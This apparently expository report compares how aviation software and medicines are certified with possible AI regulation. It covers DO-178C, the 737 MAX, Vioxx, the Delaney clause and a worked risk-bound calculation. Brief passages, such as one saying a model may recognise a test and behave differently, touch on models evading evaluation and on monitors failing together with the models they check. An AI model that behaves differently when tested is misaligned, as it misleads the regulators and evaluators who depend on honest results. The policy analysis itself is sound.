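A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised section 25.1309 from September 2024, tightened the limits on these latent failures. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant ones where practical and otherwise limit how long they last. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed just before a check is about one in 1,000, the most that the guidance normally accepts. To keep the combination at one in a billion, the main system must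 then fail no more than about once in a million hours.

### Why testing cannot reach the figure

These calculations use the failure rates of physical parts, which engineers can measure. Software has no such rate because it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that any fault in a program is there from the start and causes a failure when the program receives an input that exposes it. The failures look random because the inputs are random. Similarly, a language model that always picks the most likely token can still produce rare bad answers.

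Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the standard would also take billions of hours of running without a failure.

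Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs, measured how quickly the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend. Finding only the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and each adds less to the failure rate. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

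Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli show that testing could easily miss this. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and two versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

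Engineers also cannot easily build a safety margin into software, as they do with a bridge, because a program can work for inputs of 19 and 21 and fail at 20.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and the software that checks the answers is right. They also deny that one numerical limit applies to all software, since a short program in a reactor's protection system allows better evidence than a huge air traffic control system. Their argument is about what anyone can know before a program enters service, so a particular program might still be good enough.

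### Rigour in place of a number

Aviation regulators responded by asking for evidence about how a company develops its software. They use DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, as guidance. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* notes that DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. Neither edition sets a maximum failure rate for software, because the committees that wrote them did not trust any method of estimating how often software fails.

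The manufacturer works out what could happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. The severity of that outcome determines the development assurance level, which runs from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no safety effect. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives and pass stricter tests. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B and 62 for C.

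| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition within each decision, separately |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At the higher levels, the company writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, and links each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Reviewers look for code that no requirement explains. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. The company keeps records of its test results, known problems and every change so the regulator can inspect them.

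Level A requires more than tests that run every statement and make every decision come out both true and false. Suppose the software should reverse an engine's thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer writes "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true runs every statement, and the program passes. A second test with both conditions false makes the decision come out false, and the program passes again. Level A also requires tests in which only one condition is true. When the lever is pulled with the wheels off the ground, the program reverses the thrust, which exposes the mistake.

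These methods catch mistakes in turning requirements into code. They are less effective against a bad requirement, because a programmer can implement it perfectly. They also work poorly for neural networks. A network may run the same few lines of arithmetic for every answer, so a handful of tests could exercise all the code while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

### The 737 MAX

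The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds, as they were trained to do for other faults in the same part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the classification.

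Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, wrong readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots dealt with several other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted activation without simulating the sensor failure and the alarms it would set off. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

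The assumption about pilots mattered so much because it affected the hazard class, on which the rest of the assessment depended. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited a design that one bad sensor could trigger. Classing it as major allowed that design, along with a probability limit 10,000 times looser and less demanding software work. The software did what Boeing had specified, so more rigorous coding alone would probably not have saved anyone.

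After the first crash, FAA staff analysed the risk and estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a change. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Because the first crash happened so early in the aircraft's service, the FAA could instead have doubted the original analysis and grounded the fleet.

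Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree, acts only once for each event, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots also train for the failure in a simulator. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020. The FAA says its 2024 guidance carries out that law's instruction to make manufacturers clearly document failures and pilots' response times.

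Under the guidance, manufacturers should now verify that crews will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. In complex situations, specialists may need simulator or flight tests to confirm this. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is manageable, manufacturers may assume that the pilots respond correctly, so a calculation that aims for one in a billion still includes a yes-or-no judgement about the pilots' response.

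### Machine learning in aircraft

Regulators are now extending process rules to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or share tasks with them, and EASA plans further rules to apply it to particular parts of aviation. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA favoured starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones.

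EASA's approach replaces some of the usual evidence about code with evidence about data and training. A developer defines the operating domain, shows that the data represent it, and tests the trained model on new examples from it. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the domain might specify runway types, weather and light. The system should also detect when conditions fall outside the domain, so it can warn the pilots or hand over to them. The handover depends on how the pilots react, which was the weak point in Boeing's analysis.

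Both agencies distinguish a model that finishes learning before approval from one that continues to learn in service. EASA's 2024 guidance, on which its proposal builds, covers only the first kind. In its roadmap, the FAA calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" systems. It expects learning systems to need a different method of assurance because they may change after regulators approve them.

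A regulator of general-purpose AI could adopt the same limit by treating every new set of weights as a modified product. An aircraft manufacturer must assess how a modification affects the existing safety analysis, and an AI developer could do the same after each round of training. An agent that saves notes between tasks can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed, so the rule would also have to cover stored memory. The operating domain would be harder to copy for an open-ended assistant.

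### What critics say about process standards

A developer can comply fully with a process standard and still have an unsafe product. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summarised the aviation position as requiring a very low probability of failure, then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that the requirement had been met. They later acknowledged that some people had called this summary a caricature.

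They also calculated how much a method's past success proves. Suppose a company has used a development method n times, and every product met its reliability target. For someone with no other evidence, the chance that the next product also meets it is:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Reaching 99.9% would take about 1,000 successes. Frontier developers release a few major models a year and keep changing how they train them, so their record would support a much lower figure.

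Aviation software has a good safety record, but its standards may not be the reason. Careful engineers, slow design changes and lessons from accidents could explain some of the record. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, say that little is known about whether such standards work, and they call relying on them without collecting the data to find out an unplanned experiment. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, for example, that nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

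A checklist can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that a company that only follows a standard in those cases may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

Some safety engineers defend the refusal to set a number, because companies required to do an impossible calculation are tempted to deceive themselves. They have a point, since a developer told to prove one in a billion could reach that figure by assuming that its safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices still means judging which will lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probability. A developer can state its uncertainty without claiming a figure it can't support.

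### What an AI standard could borrow

The FAA's treatment of independence would transfer well to AI. Under a similar rule, a developer could not count a model and its monitor as two protections until it had shown that they fail independently. It would have to test its filters regularly, as mechanics check backup systems, rather than assume they still work because nobody has reported a fault. It also could not release a model if the failure of any single safeguard could be catastrophic.

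The regulator could also use a severity scale to decide how much evidence to demand. A model that writes restaurant menus would need little, and an agent with access to a water company's controls would need a great deal. Copying aviation's one-in-a-billion figure would make less sense, because it comes from aircraft accidents and flight hours. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, the regulator should probably have outsiders check the severity class, since a developer that chose its own could lower every later requirement. If the class depended on a person stopping a misbehaving agent, the developer would have to test real supervisors with realistic workloads and distracting alarms.

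Sometimes no one can estimate a probability. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from section 25.1309 because emergencies vary too much for such a calculation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could do the same for a shutdown mechanism.

An AI regulator could also limit how reliable a developer may assume the model itself to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a safety analysis could not assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the regulator adopted that limit and allowed one serious failure in ten million uses, the developer would need other protections that let through no more than one model failure in 1,000.

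Like most reactor assessments, the FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events a manufacturer must consider. DO-178C also relies on engineers being able to write down what the software should do, which nobody has fully done for a general-purpose assistant. A process standard could still require a developer to investigate misuse, test its safeguards and record every failure. The regulator could collect those records and compare them with each developer's methods to find out which methods reduced failures. Aviation regulators have largely failed to do this for software.

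## Medicines: approval on trial evidence and surveillance after sale

Drug regulators judge a product mainly by what happens to the people who take it. Medicine may be the closest comparison for AI because many approved drugs work in ways that nobody can fully explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. The US label for lithium, a long-established treatment for bipolar disorder, still states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Regulators approve such drugs based on their measured effects in samples of patients, and AI developers likewise have to test models whose workings they can't explain.

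### Safe and effective

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) describes how the FDA found the evidence for the drug Lutrexin too weak to support its maker's claims, yet let it go on sale because the law covered only safety. A new drug was also approved automatically if the FDA didn't object in time.

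Congress changed both rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The current statute, as published by govinfo, requires the FDA to refuse approval without "substantial evidence" that a drug will do what its label claims, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it works. The FDA must also refuse approval if the tests do not show that the drug is safe or there is too little information to tell. The company bears the burden of proof, and the statute sets no numerical threshold for meeting it.

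Companies gather the evidence in stages, giving the drug to more people only after the previous stage has provided some evidence that this is reasonable. After animal tests, they need the FDA's permission to begin trials in people. In phase 1, they usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a tolerable dose. They then test it on up to a few hundred patients in phase 2, and on hundreds or thousands in phase 3. Late-stage trials typically assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, without telling patients or doctors who got which.

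In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), Justice Marshall wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that few if any drugs are completely safe, and that the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk. The FDA might well approve a cancer drug whose side effects killed one patient in 100 if it saved ten in 100 who would otherwise have died. It would almost certainly refuse a headache pill that killed one user in 10,000, because 2,000 people would die if 20 million took it, and other pills already provide the same relief.

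The patients in the Rutherford case had terminal cancer and wanted laetrile, an unproven remedy made from fruit kernels. A lower court had held that safety was a meaningless standard for people who were dying. Marshall disagreed, partly because even a harmless drug is dangerous if a patient takes it instead of a treatment that works.

Benefit and risk are easier to weigh when the same person gets both. A patient who takes a cancer drug accepts the side effects in the hope of living longer. But if an AI system helps someone poison a reservoir, the victims may never have used the system.

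### One trial or two

For decades, the FDA usually expected two successful late-stage trials, partly because a single success can be a false positive. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter late-stage trials and only 100 of them work. A trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and, by the usual statistical standard, a useless one 2.5% of the time. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so a fifth of the successes are false. If every drug must also pass a second, independent trial, 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug remain. But if half of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the successes after a single trial would be false.

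The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says that one trial at the usual standard may not be enough when the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood. It also says that two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because identical trials can share a flaw.

Since 1997, US law has allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which might come from a related disease or a similar drug. In February 2026, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made this the agency's default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market with one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive, so the change was smaller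 than it sounds. AJMC expects it to matter most for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often had only one trial already.

The FDA can still ask for a second trial, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may have to justify doing so under the draft. Former senior officials raised concerns about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). Leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The comment period on the draft closed that month, and the FDA had not issued a final version by early December.

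### What a trial can miss

A trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small to show that it is safe. Suppose 3,000 patients join a late-stage trial and half of them take the drug. If none of those 1,500 has a particular side effect, the rule of three shows only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 500. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing in the trial. If two million people take the drug after approval, about 200 of them will have it.

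Harms that develop slowly are even harder to find. The FDA's draft refers companies to a 1995 international guideline on long-term drugs for conditions that don't threaten life. Under that guideline, companies should collect safety data on about 1,500 people, but only 100 of them need to have taken the drug for a year. A harm that affects one in 100 patients after a year's use would have more than a one in three chance of being missed.

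### Vioxx

Trials and doctors can also miss quite a common harm if people often suffer it without taking the drug. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which was meant to be easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs, in May 1999. According to its label, about 800 arthritis patients had taken it for a year or more in the early trials.

In a later trial, VIGOR, about 8,000 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach problems, but it had 20 heart attacks compared with four in the naproxen group. The article published in November 2000 left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the results couldn't show whether Merck was right. The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

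In a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Adjusted for time on treatment, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

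An ordinary doctor could hardly have noticed the difference. With 100 patients on Vioxx for a year, the doctor would have expected one or two such events instead of about one. A one-year trial would need about 3,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

AI systems could cause harm that is similarly hard to notice. If a medical chatbot made its users slightly more likely to ignore a serious symptom, no single case would look strange, because people who don't use chatbots also ignore symptoms. Incident reports probably wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar people who don't use it.

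Even after the withdrawal, experts disagreed about whether Vioxx was too dangerous to sell. In February 2005, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market. Merck did not bring it back, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

### Reports, restrictions and withdrawal

Once a drug is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can also report reactions, but most aren't required to. These reports work well for detecting rare and striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. They are a poor way to measure how often a harm occurs, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug.

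After Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale, and had it build a system for searching medical and insurance records. But the follow-up studies are often late. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. These delays are a weakness in the one-trial policy because, according to Clinical Supply Leader, evidence gathered after approval must now partly replace a second trial.

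The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, the drug that had led Congress to tighten the law, for a painful complication of leprosy. The approval required that only registered doctors and pharmacies supply it and that women who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests. The FDA allowed the drug because a small group of patients could benefit from it and the restrictions kept it from most of the people it could harm.

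The statute requires the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval if the drug "is not shown to be safe" once new evidence is included. The company therefore still carries the burden of proof, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The company is entitled to a hearing first, unless the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health" and suspends approval at once. Companies often withdraw a drug themselves, as Merck did. Supplies of the drug then run out, which doesn't happen with an AI model whose weights have been released.

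### Off-label prescribing

The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, called indications, but US doctors may also prescribe it off-label, for other uses. A study of common drugs found that about a fifth of prescriptions in 2001 were off-label, and nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Some off-label uses are standard care, especially for children and cancer patients, on whom companies may have run few trials.

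In the 1990s, doctors prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together to millions of Americans. The FDA had approved each drug separately but never the combination. In 1997, after doctors reported damaged heart valves in patients who had taken both, the makers withdrew fenfluramine and a closely related drug. People who connect an approved AI model to a tool that nobody tested with it take a similar risk.

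Off-label prescribing shows that a regulator can require evidence for a few uses of a drug and tolerate many others without it. But a trained, licensed doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug and can lose that licence for recklessness, and the maker generally may not promote unapproved uses. In 2011, Merck agreed to pay $950 million to settle charges and claims over its marketing of Vioxx, including promotion for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of the doctor, and its maker usually advertises it for almost everything.

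### The Delaney clause

In 1958, Congress added an absolute rule to US food law. Under the Delaney clause, no food additive can be deemed safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or risk, and the FDA cannot consider the additive's benefits. The rule was reasonable at the time because scientists could not say whether any dose of a cancer-causing chemical was harmless.

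The rule became stricter in practice as detection improved, although its wording stayed the same. Chemists who had once measured contaminants in parts per million could now measure them in parts per billion or less, so they found traces in foods that had seemed free of them. More animal testing also identified more chemicals as carcinogens. In 1977, the FDA proposed banning saccharin because rats fed huge amounts had developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

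In 1986, the FDA tried to make an exception for tiny risks under a similar clause for colourings. It approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics after estimating their lifetime cancer risks at no more than one in nine million and one in 19 billion. The D.C. Circuit overturned both approvals the next year because the law allowed no exceptions.

In 1992, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, reached the same conclusion about pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed traces of four pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. Raw food came under a different law that let the agency weigh risks against benefits, so the same pesticide could be legal on raw tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste. The National Research Council had warned in 1987 that the clause could also keep out new pesticides safer than those already in use. In 1996, Congress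 exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". For cancer, regulators have generally interpreted this as a lifetime risk of about one in a million.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from food and drugs that people swallow, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the hormonal process behind those tumours does not occur in humans, and the evidence did not support claims that the dye in food put people at risk. It had banned the dye from cosmetics on similar grounds in 1990. Food makers have until January 2027 to comply with the new ban.

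The Delaney clause is simple to apply, and companies can't get around it by exaggerating a product's benefits. It also does little harm when it bans a red dye that manufacturers can replace. Saccharin had no substitute on the market, and Congress blocked its proposed ban within months. A complete-control standard for AI would probably meet the same resistance if it threatened products that people rely on. It would also become harder to meet as detection improved, because a developer that searched its records more thoroughly would find more breaches by the same model.

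### An FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval for AI, as Shibu reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). He said that convincing the FDA a drug is safe takes a great deal of work and around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

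Carpenter defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company experiment on its product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This is narrower than licensing or safety inspection. To apply it to AI, a regulator would need counterparts for the basic terms of drug approval, and the table lists some possible ones.

| Term in drug regulation | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
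|---|---|---|
| Trial | People attempt a task with and without the model; hired experts attack its safeguards | A model may recognise a test, and real attackers adapt |
| Indication | A stated use, with stated users and tools | Users of an open-ended assistant choose their own uses |
| Dose | Tokens per task, number of copies, or time an agent runs without supervision | More computing can bring out new abilities, and the limit holds only on a hosted model |
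| Side effect | A harmful answer or an unauthorised action | Nobody has a settled list of what to count |
| Surrogate endpoint (a stand-in for the real outcome, such as tumour size for survival) | How often attackers get past the safeguards | Nobody knows how well this predicts real harm |

The last row is Carpenter's suggestion. Drug regulators use surrogate endpoints to get answers sooner, but critics question whether drugs approved this way have the expected benefits. A developer that reported only how often jailbreaks succeed would leave similar doubt about how many people its model might hurt.

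Carpenter thinks AI lacks several conditions that make drug approval work, most importantly a known set of harms that researchers can count. Doctors have studied liver damage for generations, so they can recognise a case, measure its severity and estimate how often a drug causes it. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophes caused by AI. Carpenter therefore proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and models describe possible harms in detail before anyone estimates their probability. A regulator that acted on every frightening story would ban everything, so the exercise would also have to consider how people would respond.

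AI models are also harder to define as products than drugs are. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so statisticians can combine the results of thousands of patients. A developer or customer can easily alter an AI model, and a regulator would have to decide which alterations count as new products. It would need to count enough of them to keep dangerous versions from escaping review, but no more than its inspectors could handle.

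A third condition is that regulators can see who is developing a product and what tests they run. Drug companies register their trials and work with hospitals, but an AI company can train a model privately. Carpenter suggests monitoring for the large amounts of computing power and energy that training requires, and notes that regulation would be easier if only a few companies could afford to train models. A model can also escape before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, whereas a drug that fails its trials is usually not used. An AI regulator would therefore need authority over testing as well as sales, just as the FDA already has authority over human trials.

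Medicine also has institutions that help enforce the FDA's decisions. Insurers often refuse to pay for unapproved treatments, and patients can sue. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well because much of their future profit depends on products the FDA has yet to approve. An approval system might give frontier developers a similar incentive, since they release new models so often.

"FDA-style" could also mean something much weaker than a drug trial. The FDA had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI by December 2025, but Lunde, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), could link only 34 to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. One reason is that device makers can often get clearance by showing that a product resembles one already on the market.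 If frontier developers could do the same, each new model might only need to be about as safe as the one before it.

Supporters of approval regulation mostly accept that it needs preparation. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering it seriously and lists steps that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. Carpenter would also consider starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and using what regulators learn to decide whether to add more. US drug law developed roughly this way. From 1906 to 1938, the government could act against a bad drug only after it was on sale, and Congress tightened the law in 1938 and 1962 after drug disasters. Carpenter acknowledges, however, that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

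## How a risk bound for an AI system would be calculated

Nobody can run a trial to measure how often an AI system would lead to a mass poisoning, in the way that drug companies measure side effects. A developer would have to calculate that probability from the probabilities of smaller steps, much as nuclear engineers do for a meltdown. It would choose a risk threshold, describe how the system could lead to harm, estimate how likely each step is, and add a safety margin. It would then explain this reasoning in a safety case, have outsiders review it, and update it as the system changed.

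AI companies have published little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. None of the policies states a maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's policy, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability for it.

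### Choosing the threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that could trigger a safety rule. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a very rough guide to risk, so regulators should use it only to pick out models for a closer look. A model's capabilities are a better guide. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, so it is the best choice in principle, but risk estimates are still unreliable.

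Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those. Risk estimates would inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. The NRC uses its safety goals in much the same way.

A threshold also needs to specify which kinds of accident it covers. The fewer it covers, the stricter it should be, because each kind is only part of the total risk. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

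The bound also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but a group that took several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help would fall outside that period.

Regulators in existing industries do not agree on an acceptable level of risk. The yearly probability they accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed whether AI could borrow such figures at a workshop during the AI Action Summit in 2025. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of the workshop, the main concern was that frontier AI is new, keeps changing and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people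 began to discuss thresholds for it.

The history of nuclear regulation gives each side some support. The NRC adopted numerical goals, but only three decades after the Detroit reactor got its permit, and it never made them binding.

### From hazard to harm

A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so developers can't simply copy the nuclear method. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a model may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing this risk to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

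The method starts with a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. An assessor traces how each could lead to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms to their causes. In the water-supply example, the assessor might work forwards from the model's knowledge of chemistry, then start again from ten deaths and ask what must have gone wrong first. The second step might identify a different ability, such as hacking into the water company's alarms. The assessor then places each path in a broad band of likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and records the evidence and assumptions.

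### A worked example

A very simple version of the calculation has three links:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

The table applies it to one year of the water-supply example, with invented numbers.

| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can give real help with a poisoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| If so, someone uses that help in an attempt | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
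| The attempt kills ten or more people and would have failed without the help | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Product | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |

The highest product is 40,000 times the lowest. This spread overstates the uncertainty, because each extreme requires all three estimates to be badly wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range covers 90% of the plausible values, with 5% above it and 5% below. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three true values are above their ranges is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

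A more realistic range accounts for the chance that some of the errors cancel out. The estimates for misuse and harm could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If each factor of ten counts as one step, the combined size of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 steps, which is a factor of 26. If both estimates were wrong by the full factor of ten in the same direction, the error would be two steps, a factor of 100. The capability estimate adds little because its range is narrow. The 90% range for the final answer is then roughly three in a million to three in a thousand.

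However, the errors may not be independent. If the model is more capable than the developer thinks, more people may try to misuse it and more of their attempts may succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model's abilities tend to rise together. Checking this assumption soon becomes laborious, because five estimates form ten pairs that could be linked and ten form 45. The more closely the errors are linked, the closer the true range is to the stacked one.

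The central value also understates the average risk, because an estimate that is ten times too low leaves out far more risk than one that is ten times too high adds. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about seven in 10,000, seven times the central value.

### Could the result settle compliance?

Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 per year and must be met with 95% confidence, as in the water-supply example at the start. The central estimate is ten times the limit, and the upper end of the realistic range is about 270 times the limit, but there is still roughly a one in eight chance that the true figure is below it. The system would stay off the market if the developer had to prove that it complied, but the regulator might struggle to ban it if the regulator had to prove that it didn't.

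The answer would be clear under other limits. The system would pass a limit of 5% even with all three values at their highest, and fail a limit of one in ten million even with all three at their lowest.

The developer could add a filter. If it stopped 99% of attackers, the upper end of the range would fall to about one in 37,000, which is still nearly three times the limit. Stopping 99% of attackers' requests would reduce the risk less, because an attacker can keep trying.

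More testing of the model might not narrow the range much. If tests proved the capability existed, the central estimate would only double, to two in 10,000. Tests that ruled the capability out would remove this risk, but a low score rarely does that. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people would attempt a poisoning and how often they would succeed, which benchmarks don't measure. Police and intelligence agencies know more about would-be attackers than AI companies do, and Koessler and colleagues see this split in information between companies and governments as one reason the estimates are poor.

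This is also why critics call capability a poor proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues agree but argue that capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates, so a developer should use each to make up for the other's weaknesses. The developer could start with its risk limit and work backwards to a capability threshold. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the chance of an attempt is 1%, the chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model must stay below 0.1%. The developer would work out what test result corresponds to that much help and require stronger safeguards for models that reach it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had shown that its thresholds would keep risk below a stated level.

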